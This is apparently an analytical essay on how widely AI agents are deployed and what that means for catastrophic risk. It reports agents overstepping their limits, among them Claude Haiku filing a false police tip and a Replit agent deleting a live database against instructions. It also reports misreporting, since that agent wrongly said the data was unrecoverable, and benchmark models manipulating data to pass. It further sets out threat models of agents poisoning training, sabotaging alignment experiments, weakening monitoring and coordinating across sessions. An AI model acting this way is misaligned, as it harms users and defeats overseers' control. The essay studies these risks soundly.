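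The two newer figures suggest that Claude's share may be well above 90%. If engineers still wrote as much code by hand as in 2024, they would account for one forty-fifth of the total, or about 2%, and Claude for about 98%. If Claude's share were exactly 90%, engineers would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, which seems unlikely. But the filing may measure contributions and volume differently.

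Research has not sped up as much as code output has grown. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If writing code took half of a research project's time and AI made that half 45 times faster, the project would still need 51% of the original time, so it would finish slightly less than twice as fast. Much of the additional code may also have little value.

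#### What it means for Claude to lead a quarter of the research

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from 1% in March (Soni, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). The company used a scale developed by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. On the same measure, AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, and no part of the work was fully autonomous.

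Anthropic's own models rated who leads the work, so if Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the 26% estimate is too high. If the method stayed the same, the steep rise since March is better evidence than the exact level, because a constant bias would have inflated the earlier figure too. The estimate also doesn't show which systems Claude could change while leading the work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* pairs this estimate with measures of oversight and computing power. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before it went ahead, making more than a billion decisions that month and blocking about one action in 47,000.

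People could not have done this screening by hand. A billion decisions a month is about 32 million a day. A reviewer who made one decision every ten seconds would make 2,880 in eight hours, so the company would need over 11,000 reviewers working every day of the month.

The screening blocked at least 21,000 actions. Some of these were presumably harmless, and the number of dangerous actions that got through is unknown. If every block was justified and the screening caught 89% of dangerous actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test with professional testers, about 2,600 would have got through. The real number could be much lower or higher, because internal agents do different work from the agents in that test.

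Safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the portion used by AI. Both figures somewhat understate safety's share, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

AI companies have strong reasons to give research agents more to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Outsiders know about this work mainly from what the companies choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls these disclosures "patchy" and voluntary. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

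### Why access to model training is a special case

Most mistakes by an agent affect the systems it can reach. A mistake in training can also affect every system that later uses the resulting model. Suppose an AI company asks an agent to remove duplicates from a collection of training data:

1. The agent has permission to change the files, and its program has a bug that also deletes most examples of a model refusing to send money to a stranger.
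2. The remaining files look normal, so nobody notices.
3. The company trains a new model on them a few weeks later.
4. The company releases the model. Maria's shop uses it to handle refunds, and thousands of other businesses give it access to their accounts.

Maria can spot a wrong refund on her bank statement. A slight change in a model's behaviour is much harder to trace, because the company will have changed many other things between one model and the next. The company may also have to retrain the model to fix the problem, whereas a shop can often restore its database from a backup.

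An agent with the same access could do more harm if it acted deliberately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could poison the training of future models or sabotage alignment experiments, which test how to make models behave as intended. Companies rely on these experiments to decide how much to trust a model, so an agent that can alter the results can influence how much access it and its successors get.

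Companies train and run models on computing clusters, which are large groups of connected chips. An agent that can start jobs on a cluster could use it to run more copies of a model, and someone with sufficient access could copy the model's files elsewhere. One extra job may attract little attention on a cluster that already runs thousands, whereas an unexpected rented server eventually appears on a bill.

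The agents working inside an AI company may not all have this access. Many of Anthropic's 30,000 agents may be editing isolated copies of code, with tests and reviews before anything reaches a training run. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many of its agents can change training data, start large jobs or read a model's files. Those numbers would be a better measure of the danger than the share of code that AI writes.

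### Software security and shared infrastructure

Security agents look for flaws in software that many other programs depend on. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) describes how Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and web browsers. The agent could read the source code, run scripts in a sandbox and use a debugger, but it could not change the official version of SQLite. Google's researchers reported the flaw to the developers, who fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

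The agent had level 2 access, but its findings could have been valuable to an attacker, so the harm a security agent can cause depends partly on who receives its results. When Claude Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, other systems could install the code without a maintainer accepting it first. Claude Mythos 5 needed only a PyPI account to affect computers it had no direct access to.

### Refunds at a payments company

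In finance, some of the best-documented deployments are in customer service. Klarna, a Swedish payments company and bank, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. The assistant could manage refunds and returns itself, and customers could ask for a person instead. Klarna began recruiting more human staff in 2025, after its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service.

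These transactions are usually small, so the main danger is that the same mistake happens many times. If 1% of 2.3 million conversations led to a wrong refund of £20, Klarna would lose £460,000 in a month, which it could survive. An agent that could approve large loans or move a bank's own money could lose more in a single action, but there is little public evidence of such deployments.

### Prescriptions in Utah

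In January 2026, the US state of Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The system asks patients about their condition and can send a renewal to a pharmacy without a doctor's approval. The pilot covers only about 190 common medicines, a doctor must have written the original prescription, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

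A wrong renewal could seriously harm a patient who has developed a new condition since last seeing a doctor. The limits reduce this danger by excluding the riskiest drugs, such as those with a high potential for abuse.

A medical AI can also affect treatment without being able to order anything. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used an OpenAI model that read clinicians' notes and warned them about possible mistakes. In a 2025 study of 39,849 patient visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The model had only level 1 access, and clinicians made every decision. But if clinicians came to rely on its warnings, a fault in the model could affect thousands of patients.

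### What is known about Claude's role in Maven

The US military uses Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, to help find and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

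Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web. There is good reason to think Claude was part of the system, but no public evidence that it selected the school or could launch a strike itself.

A requirement for human approval also doesn't show how carefully anyone checked each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams shared the work equally, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. They could have had longer, since planners may have prepared many of the targets in advance. Even so, a person who relies on an AI system's summary may approve a strike without seeing evidence that would have changed their mind.

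### Unintended actions on real websites

An agent can affect important institutions even if nobody has given it credentials for their systems. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form and accessed data it was not supposed to have. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

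Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the tip claimed that the sender recalled seeing someone who matched a description. The agent needed only web access and a public form. Fortune reports that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

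This case shows a weakness in the four access levels. Many websites accept messages from anyone, so an agent given web access only to read, which sounds like level 1, may also be able to submit forms. It could then report a crime, make a complaint or book an appointment, and the institution that receives the form may act on it.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, IANS reports. The false tip could have been more serious if detectives had spent days following it up, or if an agent had sent thousands of similar tips.

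### A deleted database

Ordinary customers can give an agent access to live data too. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies from the application's live database. Lemkin had told it not to make any more changes without permission, but its login still allowed it to make them.

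Lemkin described the episode in public posts. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he later recovered it. The lasting harm was small, though it could have been large for a business without a usable backup. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. If an agent then made the same mistake at level 2, the customer would lose only test data.

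## What does this spread change in the argument about catastrophic risk?

The spread of agents would give an AI with harmful goals more power, but to use all of that power, the AI would have to hold those goals across more kinds of work. Nobody knows whether the added power raises the risk more than this requirement lowers it. It is clearer that a model becomes harder to withdraw once many organisations rely on it.

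### The argument in steps

The reply to critics who doubt that language models have stable goals has three steps:

1. An AI that causes a catastrophe by pursuing harmful goals has to pursue them where it has power, for example where it holds credentials, money or control of live systems.
2. A model can be inconsistent in ordinary chat, where it has little power, and still pursue the same goal wherever it has a lot.
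3. So inconsistency in chat doesn't rule out a catastrophe. As far as consistency goes, it would be enough for a harmful goal to hold across high-leverage deployments.

For a catastrophe to happen, the AI would also have to be very capable, and people would have to fail to stop it. The argument gives no reason to think that current models have a harmful goal.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a fuller version with six premises. By 2070, (1) people will be able to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power and do enormous damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity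 permanently loses control; and (6) this loss of control will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the overall probability at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that a system's objectives are the same in all circumstances. Premise 4 requires only that some systems seek power in response to some of the inputs they receive. Consistent objectives matter more for premise 5, which requires separate incidents to add up to a permanent loss of control.

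Some evidence suggests that a model's behaviour in chat is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers often describe a situation to a model and ask whether an action would be ethical, but *The Shadow Self* (2026) warns that a model may behave very differently when it has tools and can take the action itself.

But behaviour also varies from one agent task to another. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave the same models two nearly identical jobs. In both, the agent analysed experimental data, checked whether the results met statistical thresholds and wrote a report. The misconduct rate was 66.7% when the report was for a journal submission and 4.5% when it was for renewing a grant from the US National Science Foundation. In the journal task, models frequently manipulated the data to pass. If the purpose of a report can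 have that much effect, a harmful tendency in one deployment may not carry over to the next.

But the same goal can lead to different conduct. *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests how models apply values such as honesty and confidentiality in different professional settings, notes that the same value can call for different actions. The same is true of a harmful goal. An agent that wanted more access might fix bugs perfectly for months, because reliable agents get more access. Apparent counterexamples to premise 2 therefore may not refute it, but the premise is also hard to test, because a hidden goal that fits any behaviour doesn't predict much.

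### More power, but more kinds of work

A model whose agents fix bugs, do people's shopping and update hospital records has more opportunities to do harm, and more power in total, than one whose agents only fix bugs. Because many organisations build on the same few models, their agents are also likely to share flaws.

Suppose 100 companies each use a separately trained model, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. On average, one company is affected, and the chance that all 100 are affected is practically zero. If all the companies use the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that every company is affected.

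Using models for more kinds of work also makes the consistency condition harder to meet, because a goal that appears when a model edits code may not appear when it books a hotel. If there are ten kinds of high-leverage work, and a harmful goal has an independent 50% chance of appearing in each, the chance that it appears in all ten is about 0.1%. The chance is 62% that it appears in at least five and 99.9% that it appears in at least one. Adding more kinds of work makes the goal less likely to appear in all of them and more likely to appear in at least one.

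The risk therefore depends heavily on how much of the high-leverage class an AI would need to control to cause a catastrophe. An AI that needed nearly all of it would have to be very consistent, while one that needed a single bank or laboratory would not. It is also unrealistic to treat the ten kinds of work as independent, since one model may do all of them. If its goals tend to carry over from one kind of work to another, the chance of a harmful goal in all ten is higher than 0.1%, and the chance of a harmful goal in at least one is lower than 99.9%.

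Requiring a model's goal to be consistent "only where it has power" is a modest condition if the model has power in few of its uses. If it has power in 1% of them, inconsistency in the other 99% hardly matters, but if it has power in 90%, the goal has to hold nearly everywhere, which is close to the general consistency that critics doubted. Agents currently have under 5% of AI's users but do a much larger share of its work, and not all of them are at level 3. The condition is therefore still fairly modest if one counts people, and less so if one counts output tokens.

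A wider range of deployments also makes safety harder, because each new kind adds situations where an AI might have a real option to go rogue. Knowing that a harmful goal appears in only three of ten kinds of work should not reassure a developer much.

### One fault in ten million sessions

Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every ten million sessions, at random.

| | 1 million sessions a day | 100 million sessions a day |
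|---|---|---|
| Average faults per day | 0.1 | 10 |
| Average faults per year | about 37 | 3,650 |
| Chance of at least one fault on a given day | about 10% | over 99.99% |

The model is equally reliable in both columns, but an event that happens every ten days at the lower volume happens every two or three hours at the higher one.

Testing would probably miss a fault this rare. A developer would need about 30 million test sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, even if the tests resembled real use. The 141,000 cybersecurity test runs that Anthropic searched in July would have had about a 1.4% chance of including it.

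If each fault costs £5,000, the faults at the higher volume cost about £18 million a year. That cost is spread across thousands of organisations that can each repair their share of the damage, and a deleted table in one company does not contribute to a wrong payment in another.

A coordinated aim is different because one action can prepare the way for the next. For example, one session might weaken a monitoring rule so that another can copy a credential unnoticed. Random faults would rarely fit together like this. If the 100 million sessions are divided equally among 100,000 companies, each company runs 1,000 a day. The chance that a particular company has two faults on the same day is about one in 200 million. Across all the companies, that happens roughly once every five and a half years, and the two faults would probably be unrelated.

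Sessions that shared a goal wouldn't depend on this coincidence, because each could leave notes in a shared code repository or work out what would help other copies of the same model. They could also adapt when people responded. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI that doesn't seek power can do great harm with the power it already has, but it won't resist when people try to stop it.

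Faults can also occur together when the sessions share no goal. If a particular date or a faulty update triggered them, a year's 3,650 faults could all occur in sessions that start within a span of about three seconds. The annual rate would be the same, but nobody would have time to learn from the first fault before the last one happened. To tell a common trigger from a common aim, investigators would have to look at what the sessions did, especially whether some helped or hid the work of others.

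### Could one research department be enough?

How widely companies deploy agents may not matter if one narrow setting gives an AI enough power to cause a catastrophe. The obvious candidate is an AI company's own research, where agents already lead some of the work and, with the wrong permissions, could affect how the company trains later models. An AI would then need to pursue a harmful goal in only one organisation and one kind of work, and the goal could be absent when agents do other work elsewhere, such as fixing bugs or booking hotels.

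This is a good objection to measuring catastrophic risk by the number of people who use agents. If an AI in one research department is enough to cause a catastrophe, requiring it to be consistent "only where it has power" is still a modest condition, however many people use agents to shop.

But breadth still matters, because a model altered in the research department can do far more harm if many other companies then install it.

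The research route also takes several steps. An agent that tampered with training data would have to get the change past reviewers, and the new model would have to acquire the intended goal. Developers struggle to give models exactly the goals they want, so a saboteur with less control over training might well fail.

A single department is also easier to guard than 100,000 customers. A company can log every action, require two people to approve changes to training data, and repeat important experiments without the agent. That is a reason to focus scrutiny there, though it helps only if the company takes these precautions.

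### Why a widely used model is hard to withdraw

Widespread use also makes it harder to respond after discovering a problem. Suppose Maria's shop learns that the model behind its refund agent has a dangerous flaw. The agent handles 10,000 refunds a month. At six minutes each, handling them by hand would take 1,000 hours a month, or six or seven full-time staff. The shop probably let those people go, or never hired them. Thousands of other businesses that use the same model will be looking for staff in the same week.

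*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes why this kind of dependence might keep growing. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to faster competitors. Once people expect AI to take over a task, employers have less reason to train anyone to do it. As more of social and cultural life takes place through AI, people who avoid it miss out on more.

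More broadly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. A state that lives on oil revenue can be less attentive to its citizens, and in their view a state funded by taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position. Voters could try to use the state to protect their economic power, but by then the companies that profit from AI might have more influence over it than voters do.

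All of this could happen without any AI wanting power. Every system could do what its owner asked while people as a whole lost the ability to steer the outcome. The inconsistency of language models therefore doesn't protect against this scenario. The scenario also supports the weakest point in the numbered argument, because an AI with harmful goals would be harder to stop if hospitals and payment systems couldn't run without it.

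*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and similar ones for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A long recession or a shortage of chips, for example, could give institutions time to adapt.

Dependence on AI in general also differs from dependence on one model. Maria may not be able to go back to manual refunds, but she could switch to another company's model in an afternoon if her software supports it. Switching would limit the harm from a flaw in a single model, but not from a flaw that all the leading models share, and it would do little about the slower loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

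So far, the adoption record shows limited dependence on AI. Most US firms don't use it at all, and many organisations have scaled back, delayed or paused agents because of cost. An organisation that can pause its agents to save money can presumably also pause them for safety. The prediction about oversight has more support, since a classifier has taken over most approvals in Claude Code. But the classifier did better than people in Anthropic's test, so this change doesn't simply show competition reducing safety.

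### Would AI remain a tool?

An older dispute was about whether anyone would give advanced AI the power to act. Karnofsky (2012) argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that developers could avoid much of the danger by building tools rather than agents. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was reviewing the institute, a non-profit that worked on AI risk. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would score best, but the tool shows the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action.

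Karnofsky thought the tool should be "our default picture" of advanced AI, because nearly all existing software could run that way. He was right that developers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, since anyone who wants a tool today can leave out the program that carries out the model's requests. But he gave too little weight to how many people would want that program. Most AI users still mainly chat, which fits his picture, but much of the most valuable work has moved to agents.

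He also answered the claim that competition would push developers towards agents. He argued that anyone reckless enough to release a powerful agent before being very sure it was safe would probably also ignore theories of how to make agents safe. The companies that now sell agents don't fit that description very well. They released agents that still made serious mistakes, but they also pay for safety research and sometimes use it.

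In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen predicted that agents would outcompete tool AIs, partly because waiting for people puts tool AIs at an economic disadvantage. If an AI takes nine minutes to do a job and a person takes one minute to check it, removing the person saves 10% of the time. If the AI takes only one minute, removing the person saves half. The incentive to drop human review therefore grows as AI gets faster, even if the review is as useful as ever.

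The record since 2024 supports Branwen's argument well, especially in programming, where people now give agents longer tasks and let software approve most of the steps. Branwen also expected that law, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together would slow adoption. This may be happening in shopping, where agents still rarely pay without asking.

Branwen's second argument is that acting makes an AI more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more than one that studies a fixed dataset. AlphaGo, for instance, first learned to predict human moves in the board game Go, then became much stronger by playing against itself. Adoption figures can't settle this argument, because they measure how people use models, not which training methods made the models capable.

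Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) took a position between the two. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each built for a limited task, and saw little practical reason to build a single agent that pursued open-ended goals and rewrote itself. Some of the services could be agents, so the success of coding agents doesn't refute him. He also expected AI to automate much of AI research while people still directed it.

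Much of Drexler's account looks accurate. Most agents work on a bounded task and stop when they finish. He predicted that people would give AI control of fast, tactical decisions but keep strategic ones, because an AI that can make an excellent decision can also give a person excellent options to choose from. In Claude Code, people make most of the planning decisions, and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Research projects that Claude leads and personal agents with standing assignments fit his account less well.

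Drexler's case for safety also relies on variety. Independent systems could check one another's proposals, which would make collusion hard. Companies do use AI to check AI, but the classifier that reviews Claude's actions is usually another Claude model. One general model now does work that he expected many specialised systems to share. Services built on that model can look separate to customers but share the same flaw. Drexler did warn that services might interact and behave like a single agent, and he called for more research on preventing this.

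Carlsmith was more cautious about incentives. He expected demand for AI that makes plans and understands its situation, mainly because so many valuable tasks seem to require both. But he noted that people have a poor record of guessing which abilities a task requires. Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters without anything like a person's general understanding. He thought planning systems might be a minor part of an economy full of specialised ones.

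The adoption record strongly supports the first half of his claim. Customers pay billions of dollars for agents that plan and carry out long tasks. The more recent *Aren't AIs just tools?* also argues that AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. The record provides less evidence about the second half, because fixing a bug or processing a refund doesn't require an agent to understand what it could do with more power. An agent may well have that understanding anyway, since its model learned from a vast amount of text about people who wanted power and how they got it.

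Sales figures can't show whether the later premises are true. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a shorter argument with three claims: companies have strong incentives to build powerful agents, imperfectly controlled agents are easier to build and still attractive to deploy, and some of those agents deliberately seek power over people. The first claim now looks right. The second has some support, since customers kept adopting coding agents after one deleted a live database. The third concerns what agents would do with their access, so the figure of 40 million weekly users is not evidence for it.
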